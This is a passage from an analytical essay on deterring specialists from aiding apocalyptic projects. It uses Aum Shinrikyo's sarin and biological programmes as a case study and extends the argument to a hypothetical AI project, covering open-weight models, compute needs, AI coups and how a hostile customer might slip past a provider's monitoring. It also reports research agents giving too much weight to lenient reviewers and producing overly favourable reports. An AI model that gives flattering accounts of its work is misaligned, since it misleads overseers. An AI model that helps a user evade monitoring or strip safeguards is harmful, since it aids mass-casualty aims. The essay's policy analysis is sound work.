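Shared guilt explains Murai and Nakagawa better than it explains Endo and Tsuchiya, neither of whom appears among the killers of 1989. It also does not explain the subway attack very well, since four of the five men who released the gas were killing for the first time, according to *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant*. One of the five was a doctor and the others had scientific training, so they knew exactly what sarin does, yet none showed hesitation. They had lived for years on little sleep, with no outside news, in a community that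 treated doubt as a sign of spiritual weakness. Belief and habit could apparently bind people to the group even when they had no earlier murder to hide.

Tsuchiya said he could not refuse to make sarin because Murai had assigned him assistants who outranked him. Aum's penalties for disobeying a superior included torture. Its scientists still feared punishment and wanted promotion, but Asahara controlled both, and his threats were more immediate than those of the police.

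### Fear of punishment and pressure from the police

Danzig and colleagues found no sign that the risk of arrest or punishment affected Aum's commitment to chemical and biological weapons. This is the strongest evidence for the view that threats cannot deter such people, but the researchers offer more than one explanation for it. The members may have been reckless or sustained by their faith, or they may have noticed that the police were leaving them alone.

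The police gave Aum's members good reason to think they could get away with their crimes. Nakagawa dropped an Aum badge in Sakamoto's home during the struggle, but officers did not question the group until 16 days later, when Asahara and several of the killers were already in Germany. In June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a case against it. Eight people died, and the police focused on a victim who had weedkiller in his house. In January 1995 members attacked Nagaoka with the nerve agent VX. Taro Takimoto, a lawyer who helped members leave, told Ito that the police treated it as an attempted suicide. Both Nagaoka and Takimoto think the police could have prevented the subway attack by listening to their warnings.

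Aum's scientists never faced a serious risk of prison, so their case offers little evidence of how they would have reacted to one. In the earlier inequality, the severity of punishment was at its maximum but the chance of it was close to zero. Bleek argues that the group was emboldened because its early crimes went unpunished, and that a firm response to minor offences might make later, worse ones less likely.

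Aum's accidents are harder for optimists about deterrence to explain. In December 1993 Tomomitsu Niimi, one of Taguchi's killers, nearly died of the group's own sarin during an attack on the leader of a rival religion. Other members inhaled bacteria that they had reason to think were deadly. Danzig and colleagues found that these accidents did not discourage the weapons work. Someone who returns to such work after an accident like these may not be much deterred by the prospect of prison, although Aum's members had antidotes and believed that Asahara was protecting them.

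Police pressure disrupted Aum's weapons work. In October 1990 officers arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum expected a raid and removed every trace of its weapons work from the site. The three leaders spent about 50 days in custody, and a long fight with the local authorities took up much of the others' time. Because the leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, the programme suffered, and biological work did not resume until 1992. In 1993 neighbours' complaints about a smell brought police to a building in Tokyo, and Aum had to move the work it was doing there to the countryside. After newspapers reported in January 1995 that there were traces of sarin near its main compound, Aum began destroying its stocks and barred Tsuchiya from weapons work.

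This was mostly deterrence by denial, or simply interference, since it made the weapons harder to produce without making anyone want them less. It also risked prompting an attack. In March 1995 Aum learned that the police were about to raid it, and according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations the warning came from members in the armed forces. Asahara's followers hurriedly made a new batch of sarin and released it on the subway two days after planning the attack. The attack killed 13 people, and Danzig and colleagues think that a fully prepared one would have killed many more.

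Courts sentenced Asahara and 12 of his followers, including Tsuchiya, Endo and Nakagawa, to death, and Japan hanged all 13 in July 2018. Death Penalty News (2018) reports that Hayakawa was one of the seven hanged on the first day, 6 July. He had helped to kill Sakamoto almost 29 years earlier. In 1989, an execution that far off would have been easy to ignore, especially for a man who expected the world to end first.

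### The people who left

Okazaki's defection is the strongest evidence that members bound by shared guilt could still leave. He had burned the body in 1988 and helped to kill Taguchi and the Sakamoto family, so he had as much to fear from leaving as anyone. Around the time of the 1990 election he fled with $1.5 million of Aum's money. Shared guilt gave him and Asahara leverage over each other, and Danzig and colleagues report that he later negotiated with Asahara and demanded part of the money in return for his silence.

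Many monks and nuns also left after the election. The campaign had put them back in contact with ordinary life as they handed out leaflets and performed in the streets. It is unclear how many had scientific training, but none of the four scientists left. Aum quickly made up at least some of the loss. That spring about 1,000 people attended a seminar where Asahara promised protection from a coming disaster, and many took vows.

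Nagaoka's son was one of the campaigners who had left Aum. He had been eating one meal a day and sleeping a couple of hours a night when he woke one morning with amnesia and no memory of the group. He looked into Asahara's claims, decided that he had been lied to and left. He told Ito that he had since helped more than 30 others to leave. Takimoto, who worked with him from 1993, founded a group with more than 100 former members. They used long conversations without threats, starting with small doubts and working up to evidence that Asahara had faked a photograph of himself levitating, but this failed with Tsuchiya.

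Leaving Aum was dangerous. Its VX attacks in December 1994 included one on an 83-year-old man who had sheltered five former members and one that killed a man it suspected of informing the police. Former members interviewed for *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* said fear of damnation had driven them back to the group after they tried to leave. Fear of violence and damnation affected ordinary members as well as scientists, and some left despite it. Their departures suggest that commitment weakened in some members when they spent time outside or had a family to return to.

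### When a threat might have worked

Nakagawa wrote in 2016 that no member, himself included, had imagined killing anyone when they joined, and that Asahara gave orders to kill to those who trusted him most deeply, Japan Today reported. This supports the idea that the scientists could once have been deterred. But it also implies that warning them about the penalty for murder when they joined would have had no effect, because they did not think it applied to them.

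There was almost no point at which a government could have deterred Nakagawa. During his year as a hospital doctor he had a profession to lose, but he had done nothing wrong, and no government could have threatened to punish him for practising yoga. Tokyo's government recognised Aum as a religious corporation in August 1989, the month he became a monk, and he committed murder nine weeks later.

Murai had a better chance to turn back in the autumn of 1988, when all he had done was help to burn the body of a man who had died by accident. If the police had looked for the missing man within weeks, Murai would have faced a modest penalty for confessing and a much heavier one for going further. He might not have talked, since he had given up his career for Asahara, but he still had a heavier penalty to avoid until Taguchi's murder in February 1989.

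There was more time to deter Tsuchiya than the others. More than two years passed between his first visit and his vows, and almost two more before he made any sarin. Threatening him would have had the same problem as threatening Nakagawa, but arrests for the Sakamoto murders might have avoided it. If the police had made them in 1990, Tsuchiya would have had to decide whether to join a group whose leaders were on trial for killing a baby, and Murai would not have been free to give him a laboratory. Tsuchiya may still have paid some attention to the law in 1993. He told Danzig and colleagues that he ordered his equipment openly, through Aum's registered companies, because he did not think the project was illegal. The remark may be self-serving, but if true, a clear ban might have made him hesitate.

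The remaining tool for deterring the men who committed the 1989 murders was an amnesty or something like it. Okazaki was willing to sell Asahara his silence, so he might also have testified for a prosecutor who could credibly promise to spare his life. His evidence could have put Murai, Nakagawa and Asahara in prison five years before the subway attack.

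## The view that shortage of skill limits these projects more than threats do

All of Aum's biological attacks and many of its chemical ones failed, mostly for technical reasons such as harmless bacteria and broken sprayers. Some observers conclude that a fanatical project is limited mainly by the skills of the people it can find. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes 2011) quotes the columnist David Ignatius, who saw a "self-limiting quality" in such cults because their secrecy and hierarchy sometimes keep them from using materials they can easily get. If this is right, it would apply to an apocalyptic AI project too, since even a leader who doesn't care about prison needs followers with the necessary skills.

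### Secrecy and recruiting

A group secretly planning mass murder cannot advertise for a bacteriologist as a company or government can. Danzig and colleagues argue that the success of a new weapons programme depends on the supply of what it needs, however much its leaders want it to succeed. Aum had plenty of money and little trouble finding information or buying materials, but it was short of people with practical experience because it usually chose the closest match among its trusted believers for weapons work.

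Even the Aum member whose training best matched a job was often poorly suited to it. Aum put Endo, who had trained as a virologist, in charge of growing bacteria, which he seems to have understood better in theory than in practice. Kenichi Hirose, who ran bacterial production under him, was a physicist.

Secrecy also made it hard to find out what had gone wrong. Endo blamed the spraying equipment for the failed attacks, others blamed the bacteria, and Aum could not ask an outside expert who was right. Nakagawa tested one product on mice. It seemed to have no effect, but some of the mice died anyway, which left him unsure. A follower who fell into a tank of the same product nearly drowned but showed no sign of illness. Leaders also often exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

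Aum tried to hire some of the expertise it lacked. About 100 followers worked on building and running its factory for making sarin in bulk, but the factory had a serious accident in July 1994. Danzig and colleagues report that Fumihiro Joyu, who ran Aum's foreign affairs, tried to recruit Russian chemical engineers with experience making sarin. He failed, and the factory stopped operating that December.

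Aum had unusually good access to Russia for a foreign sect. Asahara took 300 followers there in March 1992 and met senior politicians. One Aum leader reportedly testified in 1997 that the factory's design came from a Russian source. Danzig and colleagues accept that Russian information may have helped with the plans, though they found no evidence that Russia contributed to the production method. If the testimony is true, Aum could get documents out of Russia but not the people who knew how to use them.

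Danzig and colleagues give no reason for Joyu's failure. He may not have found the right engineers, or he may have offered them too little. If the engineers refused because they feared punishment, this would be a rare example of deterrence working on specialists who did not share an apocalyptic group's beliefs.

The shortage of skill also depends partly on threats. Aum hid its work largely because it feared discovery, and that fear limited whom it could recruit even when the police were not investigating it. Danzig and colleagues give other reasons it preferred to do things itself, including a spirit of independence, an inflated view of its own abilities and a wish to save time and money. But without fear of the police, it could at least have advertised for a bacteriologist, though many would presumably have turned it down.

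### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Endo might have struggled even if he had read every relevant paper, because some skills are hard to learn from writing. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and passed on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from one another. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making the weapons. It suggests that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense become uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

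An article in The Independent describes how physicists at the start of the Manhattan Project underestimated how hard it would be to build the bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had not expected to be difficult.

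An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence against this view, at least for design. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the project, which was meant to find out whether a small country could do the same. The physicists produced a design, but they did not have to build the weapon, the task for which Los Alamos needed most of its engineers.

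Danzig and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why Aum's chemists did better than its biologists. They think a chemist can learn more of what he needs from the literature, whereas growing dangerous organisms is closer to a craft, like playing a sport or speaking a foreign language. CNAS reported that Danzig said at the study's launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Aum's chemists also found it easier to buy materials and could check their results quickly, while its biologists never knew for certain what they had made.

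The comparison rests on very few people. Tsuchiya was an exceptionally able chemist, and other members reportedly considered Endo clumsy, so the difference may be due partly to the two men and not only to their fields. Danzig and colleagues acknowledge this but think the more general causes matter more. They also list several possible reasons why Aum's first biological product failed, and can't say which was responsible. Bleek notes that the biological programme has received much less attention than the chemical one, presumably in part because so little information about it is available.

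### Rank and fantasy

Aum also made poor use of the skills it had. Endo's rank protected his programme through repeated failures, while others saw Tsuchiya as a quiet junior who supplied technical skill. Asahara gave both men the same religious title, so rank did not follow religious standing exactly, but of the two, only Endo headed one of Aum's internal ministries.

Tsuchiya said that in 1994 he and Nakagawa, a doctor, disagreed about how to scale up one stage of production. Another member sided with Nakagawa, though Tsuchiya thought that neither of them understood any chemistry. Tsuchiya protested to Murai, who scolded him severely, and Aum used Nakagawa's method. Tsuchiya concluded that he had lost the argument because of his low position. His account may be unfair to the others, but it fits other findings by Danzig and colleagues. Asahara demanded attacks at short notice and his lieutenants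 set production targets that were far too high, which led to accidents.

Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) argue in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* that "unchecked fantastical thinking", self-imposed ideological limits and capricious leadership hampered Aum's engineering despite the group's considerable wealth.

Aum's search for uranium is a good example of a fanciful project. In September 1993 Asahara flew to Western Australia with 24 followers for eight days, apparently mainly to prospect for uranium on a remote sheep station. The followers included Endo and Nakagawa, whom an Australian court fined for carrying dangerous goods on the aircraft. Aum sold the property within about a year. Danzig and colleagues write that an observer who knew only about the nuclear programme would have thought the group bizarre but basically harmless.

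Aum's ideology restricted its choice of people as well as its plans. Women held three of its five highest religious titles, yet had no major part in the weapons programmes. Hisako Ishii was officially second to Asahara, but the other leaders kept her out of violent work, probably because she was a woman. It is unclear whether any of Aum's women had scientific skills it needed, but excluding them can only have made the shortage worse. Ideology and paranoia also led Aum to build its own pumps and sprayers, which often clogged, overheated or caught fire.

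### What one chemist could do

Tsuchiya is the obvious counterexample to the idea that a shortage of skill makes such groups harmless. He learned the basics mainly from published scientific literature and added his own improvements. With a few colleagues, most of them less qualified, he made the nerve agent that Aum used to kill people in Matsumoto and Tokyo. The National Academies' *Appendix E* (2024), a set of case studies for a report on American strategy against chemical terrorism, calls the group's capability remarkable because producing that much nerve agent would ordinarily require state backing.

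But Aum could not turn what Tsuchiya did in a laboratory into industrial production. That would have required engineers, whom Joyu tried and failed to hire. Nakagawa nevertheless believed Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of a programme he had worked on, though he could not know whether it would have succeeded.

Aum had Tsuchiya largely by luck, since he had joined for religious reasons. A shortage of skill therefore protects much better against any one group than against all of them. Suppose a fanatical group has a 5% chance of including someone as able as Tsuchiya. Among 20 such groups, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Danzig and colleagues compare the risk to Russian roulette, because most of these groups will prove harmless and it is hard to tell in advance which will not.

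### The Islamic State's captured workforce

A group that controls territory can avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and recruiting. When the Islamic State, a jihadist organisation, seized Mosul and much of northern Iraq in 2014, its new subjects included engineers, university staff and public employees. It did not need to spend years converting them before giving them work, and it had driven out the local police, so it did not have to hide from them.

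A chemist in an occupied city may have no other employer, and he may fear the occupiers more than a court that might try him years later. Prosecution and rival offers would therefore have less effect on him than on someone free to leave.

Lucey (2021), in *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, a master's thesis at Johns Hopkins University, compared the chemical weapons programmes of the Islamic State and Aum on six possible influences: a safe haven, technical experts, funding, production facilities, the support of leaders and the ability to change approaches to technology. He concluded that a safe haven or an ability to change approach made such a programme more likely. His conclusion leaves out technical experts, which seems to count against the view that skill is the main limit.

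The comparison is a weak test of that view because both groups made and used chemical weapons, so it cannot establish what would have happened to a group without experts. A safe haven can also help a group overcome a shortage of skill, since with enough time and space to experiment it can learn much of what it did not know at the start. Lucey cites researchers who point out that the Provisional Irish Republican Army developed its own mortars and that the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement, built submarines in the jungle. Lax policing gave Aum similar freedom in Japan.

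Danzig and colleagues consider cooperation between a government and a terrorist group especially dangerous because governments have a larger workforce to draw on and can bring in outside experts more easily, even though they also have to keep weapons programmes secret.

The closest equivalent for an apocalyptic AI project might be a leader who gained control of an established AI company. He would inherit researchers and engineers who had joined for ordinary reasons, so he would not need to find them among believers. But these employees would probably have other job offers, and unlike the chemist in Mosul, they could leave if they discovered what he intended.

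### Slowing a project and deterring it

A shortage of skill could stop a group from trying to build a weapon, or only slow it down. Lucey summarises an argument by James Forest, a terrorism researcher, that groups become warier of advanced weapons as the complexity, the cost and the number of experts required increase. The historical record fits this argument. When Zanders (1999) concluded in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that terrorists could acquire such weapons but would "face enormous obstacles", Aum was the only organisation known to have tried to acquire and use military chemical or biological agents on a large scale.

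The record fits other explanations too. Zanders found that terrorist organisations had shown relatively little interest in poisons and germs of any kind, and that those that used them mostly had an immediate goal. In 1984, for example, the Rajneesh movement, a religious group in Oregon, gave 751 people food poisoning to keep them from voting in a local election. It abandoned the plan when it realised this would not change the result.

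Asahara was much harder to discourage. When one weapon did not work, Aum tried another or redesigned its equipment, and it resumed work after each interruption. Aum's shortage of skill slowed the project and pushed it from biology towards chemistry, where it happened to have an able specialist, but did not persuade the leaders to stop. The fantasies and flattering reports that hampered Aum's engineering also made it harder for Asahara to see how likely he was to fail.

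Delay can still make threats more effective. Suppose the authorities have a 10% chance each year of discovering a project and punish everyone involved when they do. A project that takes two years has a 19% chance of discovery, while one that takes six years has a chance of about 47%. The uncommitted specialist in the earlier example joins if his chance of punishment is below 20%, so he would join a project he expected to take two years but not one he expected to take six. The leader would go ahead with either if he expected to succeed.

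Aum took almost five years to get from its first work with bacteria to the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues stress that terrorists need time for trial and error. Aum's shortage of skill gave the Japanese police those years to discover its work, but they seldom investigated the group, so the yearly chance of discovery stayed low and the delay did Aum little harm.

### Which conditions apply to AI

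Secrecy would probably restrict an apocalyptic AI project less than it restricted Aum. Making nerve agent has few innocent explanations, but training a model is ordinary commercial work. A leader could register a company, advertise for engineers and pay them well without mentioning his purpose. He would need believers only for tasks that revealed it, such as removing safeguards for a harmful use or planning an attack. But if governments or journalists learned his purpose, he might have to hide the whole project, and he would then face a shortage of skill similar to Aum's.

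Much of the knowledge an apocalyptic AI project would need is explicit. Researchers publish many of their methods, and open-weight models are available to download. Unlike a bacteriologist's skill, a trained model can be copied exactly, so the project could use the product of the developers' tacit knowledge without acquiring that knowledge. It would still need skilled people to improve the model substantially or to diagnose an unexpected fault, although AI systems may increasingly do some of this work.

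A small team adapting an existing model would therefore be in a position like Tsuchiya's in his laboratory. Training a new model at the largest scale would be more like running Aum's factory, because it would take many kinds of engineer and problems might appear only at full size. Shortage of skill should limit a project much more if its plan depends on building something better than what is available.

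Engineers can usually repeat a failed training run, and they learn something from each attempt. They can also measure a model's performance on standard tests, so they are less likely than Endo to spend years without knowing whether their product works. A failed run does not poison anyone or cause a smell that neighbours might report to the police. But large runs are expensive and need many chips, and a government that tracked chips might notice a project that kept repeating such runs. Money and hardware could then limit the project more than skill does.

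Trial and error would help less with the project's final aim. Engineers can test whether a model writes good code, but they cannot fully test a plan to end humanity, and a partial attempt might expose them. Aum could practise because its early attacks failed without attracting attention. An AI project could practise unnoticed only in simulations or on small targets, and the exercises might reveal the project's purpose to its staff.

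## The view that AI will remove the need to recruit

Threats, better offers and shortages of skill all hold a leader back through the people he has to recruit. A fourth view is that he will soon need few or none of those people. He could give the research to AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, including writing code, running experiments and searching the web. Or he could skip most of the research by downloading an open-weight model that somebody else has trained. Governments would then have only the leader left to deter, and he is the hardest person for them to deter.

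This argument works even if AI replaces only some of the specialists. In the earlier example, threats left a project with five of the ten people it needed. If AI tools let two people do the work of ten, five is more than enough. In general, if a project needs n people and M would join without threats, threats stop it only if they deter a fraction of those M greater than 1 − n/M. With the example's 50 willing recruits, threats must deter more than 80% if the project needs ten people and more than 96% if it needs two. If it needs nobody, deterring every specialist would not stop it.

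### Whether the need for cooperation restrains fanatics

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a similar argument about coups. Until now, coups have needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused. Advanced AI might do those people's jobs, so a very small group could take power without persuading many others.

Aum Shinrikyo fits the first half of this argument poorly. The consciences of Asahara's scientists hardly restrained him. His bigger obstacle was getting help from outside the group, such as from the Russian chemical engineers whom Aum tried and failed to hire. An AI system that could have replaced those engineers would have helped him a great deal.

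A dictator needs tax collectors and police for as long as he rules, but a leader who wants humanity to end needs help only until the catastrophe, so in that respect the need for cooperation restrains him less. However, a dictator can promise his supporters money and high office once he wins, while someone planning everybody's death cannot even tell his followers, as Asahara did, that they will survive. He has to convert people, deceive them or pay them in advance. His recruits should therefore be harder to find, and he has more to gain than a dictator from machines that do their work.

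An apocalyptic leader may be quicker than a coup plotter to rely on AI instead of recruits. Someone who plans a coup with AI has to worry that the system, or whoever controls it, will keep the power he meant to have. A leader who would welcome AI replacing humans has less reason to mind losing control, though he still needs a system that will carry out his plan.

### What AI companies say about their own research

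In September, Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The share had been below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on how Anthropic reached the number.

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another rated how far AI had taken it over, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", the level just below full autonomy, means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy. The figures are self-reported,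 and Anthropic's own product did the rating. They measure how much of the work AI does, not how many people a company could do without.

OpenAI has published a target: a model that can work as an AI researcher by March 2028.

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published an outside check for which it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR's wider estimate, a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, applies to tasks that are easy to measure. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain.

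METR's findings on autonomy matter more to a leader without scientists. Human researchers remained in control at Anthropic and used AI largely as an assistant. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, but saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

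Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. One of the company's founders defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. If he is right, the redactions also keep useful details from an apocalyptic project.

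### How many people the speed-up could save

Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. There are good reasons to distrust this number. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited its own research on how inaccurately people answer such questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's claim that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He estimates that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

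These estimates imply very different staffing needs. If training a new model would take 300 specialists without AI, doubling their output would cut the number to 150, and a twelvefold gain would cut it to 25. The Decoder describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. At that rate, three specialists could train the model.

Dividing the staff in this way overstates the reduction, because AI speeds up some jobs more than others. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, The Decoder reports. If AI did 90% of the work and didn't help with the rest, the project would still need 30 people, however fast the AI was. To get down to three, AI would have to do 99%. The last few jobs would probably require the most judgment, so people able to do them would be scarce.

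A smaller staff is also less likely to expose the project. Suppose everyone on it knows its purpose and each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 95% with 150 staff, 40% with 25 and 6% with three. If a report always led to punishment for everyone, the uncommitted specialist in the earlier example, who joins when his risk of punishment is below 20%, would refuse to be one of 25 but agree to be one of three. AI would then reduce the number of recruits the leader needs and make each of them easier to persuade. But if the authorities found one of the three, losing that person could end the project.

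### What agents do without specialists

Anthropic's figures describe agents that work alongside some of the most skilled people in the field. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents that worked almost alone. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model usually handles. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and web access. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

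The agents completed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The organisers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The research itself was poor. On a scale of one to six, the authors gave one paper a two and the other a one, both clear rejections. The agents began with reasonable ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

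This is strong evidence that agents could supply something Aum lacked. Aum struggled to keep its equipment running, and these agents dealt with nearly every technical fault they met. But like Endo, they were weak at working out why something had failed and what to try next. They received better criticism than he did, since AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. In their final reports, they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the reviewers. A leader with no specialists could not easily tell that such a report was too favourable, and Asahara had the same trouble with his lieutenants.

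Two rejected papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have appeared since. A more important limitation, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a score that a computer can check. Agents are much better at the second kind of work.

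A leader might need only to repeat published methods, not do original research, in which case the engineering result would be the relevant one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that asks models to reproduce the results of published studies from their code and data. In 2024 models succeeded about 20% of the time, and 15 months later they had nearly reached the maximum score.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

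The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are somewhat behind the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. From January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average about as good as the leading closed model had been four months earlier. The average gap rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, instead of being statistically hard to tell apart from it.

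The true gap is probably larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public ones, and that companies do not always release their best models. METR's assessment supports the second point, since it covered three unreleased internal Anthropic models.

The most recent figures measure skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, one of the more worrying abilities a hostile project could acquire.

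| Who measured | What they measured | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in earlier tests, so by its measure the open models were catching up. Its American counterpart, CAISI, studied the same model as AISI, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. None of these figures comes from the companies that made the models.

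A lag of several months gives governments and software makers time to prepare, using better models than the leader has, but it does not deter him, because he only has to wait. Going by these figures, if a closed model became good enough to replace a team of specialists, a downloadable one could follow within a year. That forecast depends on companies continuing to publish their models, which they might stop doing if the models became dangerous enough.

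### Three ways to obtain a model

How much a leader depends on specialists varies with his goal. The staff numbers below are rough guesses based on the jobs involved and on what agents could do in late 2026, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Plan | Specialists needed | Main kinds | What deterrence can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | 100 or more | Researchers; training, data and hardware engineers | Many people with good alternatives |
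| Adapt an open-weight model | 2 to 10 | Machine-learning engineers; someone to run the servers | A few people who are hard to find |
| Use a commercial model | 0 to 3 | A programmer, or nobody | Almost no staff, but the provider can refuse |

A leader who wants to train the best model in the world needs a vast number of chips as well as specialists. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, though it marks the estimate as speculative. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that would take about 58,000 chips running for 100 days, not counting experiments and failed runs. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck that would slow Anthropic in the next 12 months, but Anthropic already has the chips, money and staff that a new project would have to find.

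Chips are also easier to watch than people. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, regard them as the main point at which governments could intervene. They also suggest tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, to make sure none has joined a secret project, and they see no technical obstacle to this. Such tracking would work best against a project that needs dozens of well-known people.

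Matching a leading model costs much less than building it first. Six and a half months after Grok 4, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with almost the same score on Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fiftieth of its estimate for Grok 4. On the same assumption about chips, that would take about 670 chips running for 100 days, which a rich private group could plausibly rent. But Moonshot also had experienced researchers, and a group that could afford the chips would still have to find people like them. The case for deterring specialists may therefore be strongest for groups trying to catch up, for whom money is no longer the main obstacle.

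A project that adapts an open-weight model needs a few engineers to prepare data, adjust the model and keep it running. Agents could already do much of this, judging by the engineering in experiments by Kirgis and colleagues. Hardware is a modest obstacle. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, which requires a cluster of AI chips. Smaller models need much less, and Epoch found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the best closed ones within a year.

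Threats to the project's staff have little effect in this case. A leader who needs two to ten people might manage with the believers he already has, as Aum did with Tsuchiya. Any outsiders he hired could be ordinary contractors doing ordinary work.

The people a government could still influence are those who publish the models. They work openly for registered companies and want to keep doing so, so their position is like that of the financiers in the terrorism literature. A penalty for releasing a model with dangerous abilities might well deter them. But several of the leading publishers, including Moonshot and Z.ai, are Chinese, so an American or European law would not easily reach them. The American government has also moved in the other direction. Its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier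 on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Barnett and colleagues consider it very hard for a government to stop malicious people from using a model once a company has published it. A model that nobody could adapt to new purposes would help, but they think the technology for making one is far from ready.

**Using a commercial model.** A leader who pays for access to a closed model might need no specialists. He would get the strongest systems on sale, but the company that owns them would process every request on its own computers. Like a chemist, it could refuse to help him, and it could also close his account or give its records to the police. He could not keep the model working for him through religious conversion, imprisonment or complicity in a murder, as he might with a chemist.

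It is less clear how reliably a provider would notice him. Anthropic's figures on the AI agents it uses internally give some idea of the scale of the problem. In August 2026 its real-time monitoring blocked about one agent action in 47,000, out of more than a billion. A second system flagged around 100,000 conversation records a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer, IT之家 reports. Monitoring of customers may work differently, but any provider with millions of them has to leave most of the judgment to software. A leader whose requests looked like normal programming might go unnoticed, for the same reason that a specialist doing that work might not suspect him.

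If one provider refused him, he would try another. If they all refused, he could use an open-weight model, which on current figures would delay him by several months or perhaps a little more. He would then need engineers to run and adapt it, and threats or better offers might still dissuade them.

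## Do scientists change course when threatened with punishment?

An engineer deciding whether to work for such a leader would weigh how likely and how severe punishment would be. Criminologists have compared how much each matters to thieves, gang members and people who owe fines, but there seem to be no such studies of scientists. However, governments have barred experts from jobs, frozen their money, prosecuted them and killed them, and journalists and researchers have recorded what some other experts did afterwards.

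### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, Nagin refines the usual finding that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Someone is punished only if the police catch him, a prosecutor charges him, a court convicts him and a judge imposes a penalty. Almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the first step, the chance of being caught. Tyler (2024) also ranks likelihood first, with speed second and severity last. Nagin is less sure that speed deters, since some people may prefer to get a prison term over with.

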